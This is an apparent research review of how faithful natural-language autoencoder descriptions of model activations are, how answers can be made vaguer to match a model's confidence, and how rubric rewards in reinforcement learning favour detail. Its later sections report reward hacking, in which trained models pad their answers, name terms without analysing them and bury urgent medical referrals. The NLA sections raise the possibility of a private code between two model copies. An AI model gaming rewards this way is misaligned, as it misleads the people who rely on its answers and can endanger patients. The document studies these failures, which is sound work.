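A false detail in a description can still help the reconstructor recover the activation. Suppose a verbalizer mentions the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* in 32% of its descriptions of passages about Korean court records, but in only 0.5% of its descriptions overall. By the earlier formula, log p(y|x) − log p(y), the title scores 6 with base-2 logarithms. A reconstructor can learn to associate the title with activations from such passages, whether or not the passages mention it. When a passage doesn't mention it, the title depends on the case but isn't supported by it, so it meets only one of the two requirements for a grounded detail.

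In an example from Lek and colleagues, the passage says that Jonn Hart's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives three names as the real one, including Kristopher Ellis and Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but the description is right that the passage reveals a person's real name, and "Ellzell" ends in "zell", as "Grizzell" does.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted single claims from descriptions and found that deleting a true claim increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one. Deleting a false claim related to the passage also increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. The results varied a lot between passages. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the reward therefore tracks how closely a claim relates to the passage, not whether it is true. If it tracked truth, they reason, deleting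 a related false claim should increase the error no more than deleting an unrelated one.

In July 2026, an independent researcher tested how much the details matter, using an NLA for Qwen 3.6-27B. A judge model rated about 90% of the specific claims as unsupported by the passages. The researcher then rewrote 400 descriptions in two ways, either swapping names, numbers and quotations for others of the same kind or changing the topics and styles while keeping the specifics. The table shows the average change in FVE, including for an NLA that Anthropic had released.

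| What the researcher changed | The researcher's NLA | Anthropic's NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Names, numbers and quotations | −0.219 | −0.394 |
| Topics and styles | −0.072 | −0.103 |

Swapping the mostly false details did three to four times as much damage as changing the themes. But the two kinds of change are hard to separate. In one description, the researcher replaced "Bing Maps" with "Stripe Payment", which changed both the name and the subject, from maps to payments.

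Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion by changing one claim at a time. Of 1,517 claims from a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, only about 2% clearly affected the reconstruction when changed. Dingeto considers this a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive, but concludes that a description's general meaning matters more than its specific facts. Both results could be right if several details in a description point to the same theme. Changing one detail would then leave others that convey the theme, while changing all of them would remove it.

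Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, also found that single details have little effect on reconstruction. In all 320 comparisons, an activation's own description led to a better reconstruction than a description of some other activation. But when a language model had changed one claim, for example from "trademark" to "copyright", the original description gave the better reconstruction only 60.2% of the time. With only 35 conversations, that margin over 50% could be chance. The test also treated the original claims as true, and many were probably false, given how few claims from the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA passed Lek and colleagues' check. Still, if changing one detail hardly affects the reward, training does little to make the verbalizer get that detail right.

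In another experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, researchers began training an NLA with summaries that Claude had deliberately made false. The finished NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as one that had started normally, with an FVE of 0.68 compared with 0.70, but a judge accepted only 0.7% of its claims, compared with 7.6%. The false summaries usually still quoted the last word of the passage correctly, which may account for much of its FVE.

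The two copies could also develop a private code, using false words whose meaning only they have learned. Dingeto found such codes in small models trained on artificial stories and advertisements. Most of the coded words stopped helping when a separately trained reconstructor read the descriptions. Anthropic's NLAs showed little sign of a code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowered FVE only slightly.

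### Claims about the passage and claims about the model

A claim that the passage doesn't support can still be right about the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Descriptions of the model's activations at the end of the line mentioned a rabbit, which the line does not. To test whether the model was planning to rhyme with that word, the researchers changed the rabbit in a description to a mouse and changed related words too. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. The model changed its rhyme about half the time, usually to "mouse" or "house".

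An early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions of its activations referred to Russian before anything in the question suggested it. The researchers later found faulty training examples that paired translated questions with answers in the original language, which probably explains both the descriptions and the behavior. Anyone checking the descriptions only against the question would have dismissed the references to Russian as inventions.

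Descriptions can also contain correct information that the model can't easily give when asked. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to guess the native language of people who had written essays in English. The model usually guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the essays.

Denamganaï distinguishes claims about the input text, about what the activation contains and about the model's processing as a whole. A reader can check only the first kind against the text. Lek and colleagues excluded predictions and claims about hidden computation from their scores, so neither explains the high rates of unsupported claims.

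Some claims worded as statements about the text may instead reflect the model's computation. A model that reads about Korean court records might internally represent the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok* as a related work, and the verbalizer's output might then include the title as part of the passage. Or the verbalizer, itself a full language model, might have added the title from its own training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked such claims only against the text, so their results can't distinguish these explanations.

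### Changing the reward

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reconstructor having to make a single guess. In their example, an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out up and down. But left and right average to zero, just as all four directions do, so the best single guess stays the same and the description earns no extra reward.

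Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added. It rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor remove the noise, over a range of noise levels. If the noisy copy points somewhere between right and up, the description "horizontal" lets the reconstructor infer that the original probably points right, so it now earns a reward.

The table compares the two methods. Classification accuracy is how often a judge could use the descriptions to correctly answer questions about properties of the passage, such as its topic or tense.

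| | Unsupported claims, standard → Flow-NLA | Classification accuracy, standard → Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% → 71.9% | 79.7% → 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% → 60.8% | 84.2% → 83.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 81.3% → 72.8% | 77.5% → 78.4% |

Unsupported claims fell by 9 to 17 percentage points, though they remained a majority. The Flow-NLA descriptions distinguished the paired passages nearly as well as the standard ones did, so they can't have lost much specific information, and vaguer writing is unlikely to explain the improvement. It is less clear why the claims became more accurate, because the new reward doesn't check them against the passage either.

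The independent researcher who swapped names also tried rewarding accuracy directly. A program calculated what share of the names and numbers in each description appeared in the passage. After 800 more training steps with this share as part of the reward, the share had risen from 0.124 to 0.417, while FVE stayed at about 0.42. The verbalizer evidently hadn't needed false names to achieve its earlier FVE.

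However, matching names is a weak test of truth. The description "Bob lent Alice a book" would get a perfect score for a passage in which Alice lent the book to Bob. Like factual precision, the score also does not account for what a description leaves out.

Bazzani and Mossing used a judge model that could assess whole claims. It gave high marks for specific, correct claims, almost none for vague ones, and heavy penalties for errors. With this reward applied throughout training, the verbalizer made fewer false claims, but apparently because its descriptions became vaguer and more hedged. For a passage about a university's Korean language program that mentioned Cornell gift cards, the ordinary NLA placed the event at both UC Berkeley and Loyola University Chicago. The NLA trained for accuracy described an academic event involving Korean language or culture, "likely university setting".

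This is probably because heavy penalties make a vague statement safer than a doubtful detail, as in the birthday example. Using the judge only for a final 50 updates made the checkable claims more accurate and increased vagueness less, from 3.2 to 3.6 on another judge's scale. In the Korean example, both verbalizers described the same passage from the same model's activations, so the vaguer description was due to a difference in training, not a lack of information in the activation.

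## Matching the level of detail to confidence

Bazzani and Mossing's accuracy reward made the descriptions vaguer overall. A more useful system would be vague only about the details it was likely to get wrong. Researchers have built several systems that aim for this. In such a system, a vague claim is evidence that the model was less confident.

### Giving credit for coarse answers

In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) made an early attempt to match an answer's level of detail to the model's confidence. They asked ChatGPT several times when Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born. Its answers included March 22, May 19 and August 15, 1958. The correct date is December 1, 1958, so these answers had the right year but the wrong day and month.

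Ordinary grading marks all three answers wrong, and it may also mark "1958" wrong. Yona and colleagues proposed a different kind of grading called GRANOLA, short for "granularity of labels". They built GRANOLA-EQ, the collection that Granuscore later learned from, in which each question has a list of correct answers from fine to coarse. For the author of *The Adding Machine*, the list is Elmer Rice, "an American playwright" and "a playwright". An answer is accurate if it matches anything on the list. A separate score for informativeness gives the answer at position i

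exp(−λ(i − 1))

points, where λ sets how quickly the credit falls. If λ is 0.5, the three answers earn 1, 0.61 and 0.37.

Yona and colleagues also introduced a method for producing coarse answers, Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG). The model answers the same question several times. A language model then writes the most specific answer consistent with all the attempts, or "I don't know" if they have nothing meaningful in common. For Mark Bils, the three dates should merge into "1958".

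The researchers tested two versions of Google's PaLM 2 and graded the answers twice, first accepting only the most specific answer and then also accepting coarser ones. The second grading raised accuracy by nearly 20 points for DRAG's answers but by only about 5 points for ordinary answers, because those were seldom coarse.

Those 20 points come from a change in the grading, so they overstate how many errors DRAG prevents. When both kinds of answer could earn credit for being coarse, DRAG reduced the smaller model's share of wrong answers from 50% to about 36%. Prompting the model to say "I don't know" when unsure reduced errors about as much, but it left around 20% of the questions unanswered, compared with 7% for DRAG. The percentages also imply that fully specific correct answers fell from roughly 45% to 37%, so DRAG left out some details the model would have gotten right.

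DRAG's accuracy dropped steeply under ordinary grading for subjects whose Wikipedia pages get few visitors, but leveled off when coarse answers were accepted. Yona and colleagues conclude that the models had coarse knowledge of rare subjects, but note that coarse answers are also easier to guess. If a model has only the name of Anton Volkov, the imaginary chemist from Toronto, its attempts at his birthplace might be Moscow, Kazan and Saint Petersburg. DRAG would merge these into "Russia", which is still wrong.

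### Vaguer claims with a statistical guarantee

Merging answers doesn't show how often the merged answer will be right. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025), in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, add a statistical guarantee. Their method rewrites an answer as follows:

1. Ask the model the same question many times, and have a language model group the answers by meaning.
2. Start with the most common answer and add the groups most similar to it, one step at a time. If the most common answer for the year of Brexit is 2020, then 2019 should join the set before 2016, even if the model gave 2016 more often.
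3. For each set, have a language model write a claim that fits every answer in the set and none of the answers outside it.
4. Use the claim for the smallest set that contains a chosen share of all the answers. A larger share gives a vaguer claim.

The answer about where the performer Pepi Litman was born changed from Kyiv to "a major cultural and historical center in central or eastern Ukraine", and then to such a center anywhere in Ukraine.

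In the third step, the prompt presents the answers as the beliefs of someone who may be mistaken. Without this framing, the language model often ignored answers it recognized as false, so the new claim no longer covered everything the original model had treated as possible.

The guarantee comes from choosing the share in the fourth step. Jiang and colleagues split SimpleQA at random into two halves. They used the first half to find shares that kept the error rate low enough, and the second half to check the result. The guarantee has the form

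P(error rate on new questions ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − α

where ε is the highest acceptable error rate and α is the chance that an unlucky choice of calibration questions breaks the guarantee. With ε = 0.6 and α = 0.1, the user can be at least 90% sure that no more than 60% of the rewritten claims will be wrong on average.

The guarantee assumes that new questions come from the same population as the calibration questions. A threshold that works for SimpleQA might fail on questions about medicine. The guarantee also applies to the overall error rate, so it doesn't give the probability that any particular claim is true.

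It also doesn't require the claims to be informative. Under the grading instructions, "Something" counts as correct when the answer is "Lion", and "Somebody wrote it" counts as correct for the author of *The Great Gatsby*. A system could meet even a very strict target by answering every question this vaguely.

On SimpleQA, Jiang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, a small model that does very poorly on these questions. They set ε between 0.55 and 0.95, so even the strictest target allowed more than half of the claims to be wrong. Accuracy on the second half of the questions rose as the claims became vaguer, and it stayed within the guaranteed range. They also report that their method let a small model beat GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o's published score of 38.2% comes from SimpleQA's original grading, which gives much less credit to vague answers, so the comparison may favor the small model.

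The same pattern appeared on 4,289 items from Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches on which the model did better to begin with. When simply prompted to make its claims less specific, the model often replaced names with "someone" or "something", whether or not it needed to be that vague.

### Selective abstraction

A long answer may contain dozens of claims, only some of them doubtful. Selective abstraction, the method that Goren and colleagues developed, adjusts each claim separately, in four stages:

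1. **Generation.** The model writes an ordinary answer.
2. **Atomization.** The model splits the answer into atomic claims.
3. **Abstraction.** The model rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100. If a claim falls below a chosen threshold, the model writes a series of vaguer versions, each implied by the one before, and rates those too. A program selects the most specific version that scores above the threshold. If there isn't one, it drops the claim.
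4. **Reconstruction.** The model combines the selected claims into a new answer.

Suppose a model writes, "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 27, 1892," and is 99% confident that she was American and an aviator, but less sure of the date. She was actually born on July 24, 1897.

| Version of the claim | Confidence | True? |
|---|---|---|
| born on July 27, 1892 | 35 | No |
| born in July 1892 | 45 | No |
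| born in 1892 | 70 | No |
| born in the 1890s | 96 | Yes |
| born in the 19th century | 99 | Yes |

At a threshold of 60, the program selects "born in 1892", which is vaguer but still false. At 90, it selects only the decade, and the new sentence is true: "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born in the 1890s."

Doubtful claims could instead be deleted, which would remove Earhart's birth from the sentence at either threshold. Goren and colleagues compared the two methods by the share of remaining claims that were unsupported and by how much of the original information was left. They measured information by how far a claim narrows down the possibilities. With the made-up counts in the earlier Earhart table, replacing the false date with "the 1890s" keeps about 28% of its information, while deleting it keeps none.

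Raising the threshold usually lowers both the error rate and the amount of information. Plotting one against the other gives a risk-coverage curve, and a smaller area under it means fewer errors for the same amount of information. The table shows this area, multiplied by 100, for biographies of 183 people, along with the improvement on 76 questions from LongFact, a collection covering many subjects.

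| | Deleting claims (biographies) | Making claims vaguer (biographies) | Improvement (biographies) | Improvement (LongFact) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.6 | 7.5 | 35.6% | 10.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 60.4 | 44.6 | 26.3% | 20.4% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 71.0 | 59.0 | 16.8% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 47.0 | 40.3 | 14.2% | 11.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 45.9 | 41.1 | 10.5% | 9.9% |

Making claims vaguer did better than deleting them in every case, by up to 35.61%. Part of the advantage may come from how the error rate is calculated. For example, if an answer has ten claims, four of them false, and the system flags three of the false ones, one false claim remains whether the system deletes the flagged claims or replaces them with true but vaguer ones. But the error rate is one in seven (14%) after deletion and one in ten (10%) after replacement.

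Letting the model rewrite each doubtful claim freely, without a series of versions to choose from, came closer to matching selective abstraction. Selective abstraction improved on it by only 7% to 8% on average, and did very slightly worse on gpt-oss-120b's biographies.

### How far to trust the model's confidence

Selective abstraction can't fix a false claim to which the model assigns high confidence. When Qwen3-4B wrote a biography of the American football player Darrius Heyward-Bey, 59% of its claims were unsupported. A confidence threshold of 95 only reduced that to 46%. Much of the text was still very precise, with details such as a date of birth and the number of touchdowns he scored in one college season.

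Goren and colleagues compared three measures of confidence on biographies generated by gpt-oss-120b. The confidence the model stated when asked was the best at ranking true claims above false ones, with an AUROC of 0.74. The probability the model assigned to the words of a claim scored 0.69. The probability that it answered "True" rather than "False" when asked about a claim scored 0.35, which is worse than chance.

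A stated confidence of 95 doesn't mean that 95% of such claims are true, so the researchers also use checked examples to choose the threshold. For each claim, they find the lowest threshold at which the program selects a true version. For Earhart's date of birth, this is 70, because the false "born in 1892" no longer passes. They then sort these values from lowest to highest. With 99 checked claims and a target error rate of 10%, they would use the 90th value as the threshold.

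Average error rates came close to their targets when the checked claims and the new ones came from the same collection. Thresholds chosen on LongFact worked less well on biographies. The method's guarantee also depends on the strong assumption that claims are interchangeable. A model that confuses two people may get a whole biography wrong.

### Deleting facts to reach a target

In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) aim to let the user choose the share of a response that should be correct. They call this factuality-controlled generation. Unlike Goren and colleagues, they train the model to leave out doubtful facts instead of making them vaguer.

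The training data came from biographies that Mistral-7B wrote about 500 people and other subjects. GPT-4 split each biography into facts, and Mistral-7B rated each fact by the probability that it would answer "True" rather than "False" when asked about it. If the share of facts that matched Wikipedia was below a target percentage, a program removed the lowest-rated facts until the rest met the target. GPT-4 then joined the remaining facts into a paragraph. Repeating this for targets from 10% to 100% produced 3,302 training examples.

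The researchers tested the trained model on 183 new subjects. The table shows how often a biography met its target.

| Share of facts that should be correct | No target in the prompt | Target in the prompt, no training | Target in the prompt, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

Putting an accuracy target in the prompt didn't help the untrained model. Training helped, but for each target, more than three-quarters of the biographies still missed it. The trained model met the 100% target more often than the 90% one. Any fully correct biography also meets the 90% target, so a user who wanted 90% would have done better to ask for 100%.

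This is probably because the model wrote much less when asked for 100%. Gong and colleagues found that it still included some information at that setting, but they counted facts without measuring how specific each one was. A short, bland biography may therefore come from a model that has learned to drop every doubtful detail.

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) takes a similar approach to whole questions. The user sets an accuracy target, and the model either answers or declines, so when in doubt it should decline rather than answer vaguely. The paper reports that earlier attempts to train a single model this way did not get it to respond differently to different targets.

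### Training a model to choose how precise to be

Sampling many answers or rating many claims takes time. In *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, Ellinger and Groh (2026) trained four models to answer directly at a suitable level of detail.

For each training question about when or where a well-known person was born or died, the researchers had the model answer 20 times, then trained it to give the most specific answer that at least 16 of the attempts shared. If the attempts gave different days but at least 16 agreed on the year, they trained the model to give only the year. If fewer than 16 attempts agreed on any answer, they trained it to say "I don't know". They also included some questions about other subjects.

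A correct day scored 1 point, a correct year 0.54 and a correct century 0.18. A wrong answer at any level scored −1, and declining to answer scored 0. The table shows the average scores for dates, multiplied by 100. "One fixed level" means cutting every answer back to whichever single level scored best, which was the century for LFM2.5 and the year for the other models.

| | Correct: original → fixed level → trained | Score: original → fixed level → trained |
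|---|---|---|
| LFM2.5-1.2B | 14% → 87% → 56% | −74 → 3 → 3 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 38% → 75% → 70% | −24 → 15 → 30 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61% → 84% → 70% | 20 → 29 → 38 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 50% → 83% → 63% | −3 → 30 → 16 |

Shortening Ministral's dates to just the year nearly doubled the share that were correct. So in 2026 models were still adding wrong days and months to correct years, as in the Mark Bils example.

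Training raised all four models' scores on dates. For Ministral and Qwen, the trained model clearly scored higher than it would have by always answering at one fixed level of detail, which suggests that it was choosing sensibly between fine and coarse answers. Gemma would have scored higher by always giving just the year. Results for places were more mixed, and Gemma's score fell slightly.

Ellinger and Groh also tested whether training made the models vaguer where they had been less confident. On three other sets of questions, they compared each original model's least confident quarter of answers with its most confident quarter. After training, all four models were more likely to give a coarser answer where the original confidence was low. The odds were 11.3 times as high for Qwen on one set, but only 1.3 times as high for LFM2.5 on another.

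Suppose a model gives coarser answers in 10% of the cases where its confidence is high. With the first ratio, it would do so in about 56% of the cases where its confidence is low. With the second, it would do so in about 13%, so a vague answer would be very weak evidence of low confidence.

### Reading a vague claim

In a system that works as intended, a vague claim means the model had too little confidence in the finer detail. But the vague claim is more likely to be true than the detail it replaced. In the Earhart example, replacing the date with the decade raises the model's confidence from 35 to 96.

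This gives readers a reason to trust vague text more, when they would usually trust it less. A suspicious reader might guess correctly that the model doesn't know the exact date, but the model hasn't invented one. A reader who rejected the vague claim as a confabulation would reject the part of the answer that the system had made less likely to be wrong.

The vague claim may still be less reliable than the precise ones around it. At a threshold of 90%, the program keeps Earhart's nationality in full because the model gives it 99% confidence, compared with 96% for the decade. Since the program selects the most specific version that passes, vague claims are often only just above the threshold, while some precise claims are far above it.

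Vagueness can also show *which* part of an answer is doubtful. Ellinger and Groh point out that "probably March 10, 1879" doesn't reveal whether the day, the month or the year is uncertain. "March 1879" suggests that it is the day.

A vague claim can still be wrong if the model is consistently wrong. Gemma originally gave the chemist Harold Urey's date of birth as January 29, 1898, and all 20 of its attempts gave the year as 1898. After training, it answered only "1898", which looks more cautious but is still wrong, because Urey was born in 1893.

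### Careful vagueness and filler

A model that is deliberately vague should still include whatever it can support about the particular case. Unlike filler, "born in the 1890s" rules out most people. When Yona and colleagues checked their coarse answers by hand, they called an answer trivial if someone could have written it from the question with the name removed. For example, "a music label" is a trivial answer to a question about which music label represents the singer Sarah Buxton.

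A high enough threshold can turn careful vagueness into filler. In a biography of the film director George Cukor by gpt-oss-20b, 70% of the original claims were unsupported. Selective abstraction with a threshold of 98 reduced this to 17% but kept only 18% of the information. The new version includes the sentence "At the end of his life, Cukor was an older adult."

Jiang and colleagues trained a rewriting model that produced something similar. They gave it the claim that Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994, and asked for versions at different levels of confidence. At a middle level, it wrote that he was born in 1994, and at a higher level, that he was born "on a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". The second version is vaguer than the original claim but isn't implied by it, and it's hard to see how anyone would check it.

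Scoring rules can encourage filler too. Ellinger and Groh compared their models' answers with generic ones such as "an author", counting any correct answer as better than a wrong one. The generic answers won more often than they lost against all four models, before and after training. However, training increased the share of answers that were correct and more specific than the generic ones.

A safer, vaguer answer isn't always more useful to readers. Goren and colleagues had three AI judges compare the usefulness of original answers to 100 questions with versions made vaguer by selective abstraction. The judges preferred the vaguer answer 58 times and the original 21 times, with 21 ties. But for GPT-5.2, they preferred the original 12 times out of 20 and the vaguer answer only three times. In many of those cases, the original was more detailed and about as accurate, so making it vaguer had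 little benefit.

Even a useful coarse claim doesn't show why it is coarse. The same words could have several origins:

| Why an answer gives only "the 1890s" | What the model has |
|---|---|
| A program replaced a doubtful date | A possible date, but too little confidence in it |
| The model guessed the decade from Earhart's career | Perhaps nothing about her birth |
| The question asked only for the decade | Perhaps the exact date |

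The swap test can't distinguish these cases, because the sentence fits the same people whatever its origin. A reader needs a stated reason, such as "The exact date is omitted because the model's confidence in it was low." Goren and colleagues recommend disclosing when a system has used abstraction in high-stakes settings. Their program could add such a note automatically, since it has both the original claim and the confidence ratings.

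A note that the model writes on its own is weaker evidence, because "I'm not sure of the exact date" could be a stock phrase. The models that Ellinger and Groh trained give the coarse answer directly, so there is no record of a discarded date. The reader could instead ask the original model for the exact date several times. If the dates vary but the decade doesn't, the model was probably unsure of the date. If the same date keeps coming back, the coarser answer may have left out a date the model could have supplied.

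## What happens when training rewards detail

Methods that match a model's level of detail to its confidence make vague text a more informative sign of uncertainty. But if developers take detail as a sign of knowledge and reward a model for it, the model may learn to invent details, and detail stops being a reliable sign. Several research groups have trained models with roughly this kind of reward, although most wanted more complete answers and weren't testing whether detail indicates knowledge.

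### When an invented detail pays

Suppose a program pays a bonus b for each detail in an answer. It catches a false detail with probability d, and then deducts c. If a detail has probability p of being true, adding it changes the expected score by

b − (1 − p)dc

Adding the detail raises the expected score whenever b is greater than (1 − p)dc, where p is the probability that the detail is true. Suppose the bonus b is 1 and the penalty c is 4. If the program catches half of the false details (d = 0.5), the expected penalty is 2(1 − p), so adding a detail raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be true. If the program catches one in five, the expected penalty is at most 0.8, so adding a detail always raises the expected score.

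| Chance that the detail is true | Expected gain if the program catches half of false details | Expected gain if it catches one in five |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.60 |
| 10% | −0.80 | 0.28 |
| 0% | −1.00 | 0.20 |

With the better checker, a model that had learned to maximize its score would leave out any date it estimated was less than 50% likely to be correct, so a missing date would suggest that the model lacked that information. With the worse checker, it would always give a date, and readers couldn't use the amount of detail to judge what information it had.

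Raising the penalty from 4 to 10 would make up for the worse checker, since 0.2 × 10 equals 0.5 × 4. But checkers also flag some true details. If this one flagged one in ten, even a detail that was certain to be true would lose 1 point on average, which cancels its bonus. Training would then no longer reward the model for including any details.

The calculation assumes that the model can estimate p and that training finds the best strategy. Both assumptions may be false in real training, so experiments are needed.

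### What a model learns from questions it can't answer

An early experiment suggests that a model can learn to invent details even without an extra reward for them. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied fine-tuning, in which developers train a model further on example questions with answers. Some of the questions are about things the model didn't learn in pretraining. The model can't easily connect such a question to its answer, but it can learn what *kind* of answer these questions usually get. Kang and colleagues call this a "blind guess" and predicted that the model would give it whenever a new question was unfamiliar.

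The experiments testing this used Llama 2 7B, a small model that is now several generations old. In one multiple-choice experiment, the correct answers to familiar training examples were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, while the answers to unfamiliar ones were half B and half C. On new questions, the less familiar the subject, the closer the model came to splitting its answers between B and C.

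They also fine-tuned three versions of the model on trivia questions:

| Answers in the training examples | Behavior on unfamiliar new questions |
|---|---|
| The correct answer to every question | More and more wrong answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, correct answers for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
| The same number of "I don't know" answers, but not tied to unfamiliar questions | "I don't know" about as often as on familiar questions |

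The last version is an important control. It was trained on as many examples of admitting ignorance as the second, but it didn't learn *when* to admit it.

This predicts that whoever writes the training examples largely determines how detailed a model's confabulations are. If the training biographies of obscure people are full of birth dates, universities and prizes, the model should write about other obscure people in similar detail. If those biographies give only a profession and a country, it should write something short and vague. Vague text would then be a sign of missing knowledge in a model trained on the sparse biographies, but not in one trained on the detailed ones.

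Kang and colleagues give some examples that fit this prediction. After ordinary fine-tuning on plot summaries, the model described *Sam and Friends*, an early television puppet show by Jim Henson, as the story of a small yellow dog and a boy named Jimmy. The researchers observe that the model's answers about less familiar titles had about as much detail as its other answers but more errors, though they base this on a few examples and did not measure specificity. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) cites this study and three others as evidence that fine-tuning on unfamiliar knowledge can increase hallucination. Hallucinations can become more frequent without becoming more detailed, so the prediction about detail has less support than the general result.

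### Rewards for covering a checklist

Developers also train models with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Medical advice and other long answers are hard to score as simply right or wrong, so developers often use a rubric, a checklist of criteria written for one particular question. A language model acting as grader decides which criteria the answer meets. The reward is the coverage

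Σ wⱼsⱼ / Σ wⱼ

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and sⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not.

Coverage is related to specificity but isn't the same thing. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) sorted the criteria in a set of medical rubrics and found that 49.4% of the weight went to specific assertions. One criterion, for example, requires the answer to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. But safety disclaimers and style together had another 20%, and a precise detail that isn't in the rubric earns no points.

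Only 3.6% of the rubric's weight was for being correct, so a false claim usually doesn't lower the score, as if d in the formula were close to zero. The model doesn't have the rubric when it answers, so it scores best by mentioning everything the rubric might include.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small openly available model, on about 12,500 medical prompts with this kind of reward. They then had three leading models, without the rubric, compare the trained model's answers with the original model's and rate both from 1 to 7.

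| | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Completeness rose by 1.07 points while factual correctness fell by 0.85. The three models also compared the answers using the rubric. Both comparisons had a clear winner on 432 prompts, and on 304 of these the trained model won with the rubric and the original model won without it.

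These ratings could have fallen without the model's individual claims becoming less reliable, because the rating instructions define factual correctness by the *number* of errors: one or two errors earn a 5, three or four earn a 3, and five or more earn a 1. The average answer nearly tripled in length during training, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. If 10% of claims are false, an answer with 10 claims has one error and earns a 5, while an answer with 30 claims has three errors and earns a 3. The researchers' counts give some support to this explanation. Answers that met more of the criteria contained more false claims, but the share of claims that were false had practically no relationship with the number of criteria met.

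Longer, more specific answers from the trained model contain more falsehoods, and their extra detail is not evidence that any particular claim is true.

Training with a weaker grader led to a much higher share of wrong credits. The results above come from training with a strong grader, GPT-OSS-120B. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the training with GPT-4o-mini, which is cheaper and less accurate, and looked at the criteria for which the model had just begun to get credit. On the medical prompts, the three leading models unanimously rejected 39% of these credits at first and 65% by the end. With the strong grader, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Some of the wrongly credited answers touched on the right topic but didn't make the specific claim that the criterion required.

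### Paying for names without substance

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested more directly what raises such a reward. Before training anything, the researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. The table compares ordinary coverage with ProRubric, an alternative they designed. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning raised either reward by about 1 point, so the smallest changes in the table mean little.

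| Edit to the answer | Change in ordinary coverage reward | Change in ProRubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Name a concrete item without analyzing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

A specific name raised the ordinary reward far more than a general topic did, even if the answer made no use of the name. Deleting the advice the patient most needed barely lowered the reward.

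The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B with the ordinary reward. Its coverage on HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of medical conversations with scoring criteria, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that doctors had written and the training hadn't used, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral should not be buried in a long text.

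ProRubric sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where to send the patient. A group earns credit only if the answer meets all of its criteria and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care, so the model can't make up for missing the key decision with easy points in the same group. Training with this reward gave a coverage of 35.0 and a score of 36.8 on the doctors' criteria, better than ordinary coverage on both counts but still far below the untrained model's 54.1.

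Shortening the ordinary model's answers by 42% raised the score on the doctors' criteria only from 26.0 to 27.1, so length alone doesn't explain the damage.

None of these scores measures truth. A term that the model names without analyzing may be accurate, so the study is stronger evidence that the model adds detail without analysis than that it invents detail. The effect also depends on the criteria. In science, where a criterion might require deriving a particular energy, naming an item left the reward unchanged in 195 of 300 cases.

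### Charging for every unnecessary or false sentence

FORK, a reward that Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, published in October, keeps the rubric but adds a cost for padding and errors. The grader works as follows:

1. It splits the answer into sentences and drops greetings, headings and the like.
2. It matches each sentence to the criteria that the sentence helps to meet. Every criterion has one point of credit, which its matching sentences share equally. If four sentences make the same point, each gets a quarter of the credit.
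3. It chooses a threshold and counts a sentence as necessary if its total credit is at or above that threshold.
4. Separately, it judges whether each sentence is factually correct.

For an answer with n sentences, precision P is

P = (1/n) Σ NᵢCᵢ

where Nᵢ is 1 if sentence i is necessary and Cᵢ is 1 if it is correct. With R for the rubric coverage, the reward is

(1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

β sets how much coverage counts relative to precision, and at β = 1 they count equally. This kind of average is low if either part is low, so a model can't get a high reward by maximizing one and neglecting the other.

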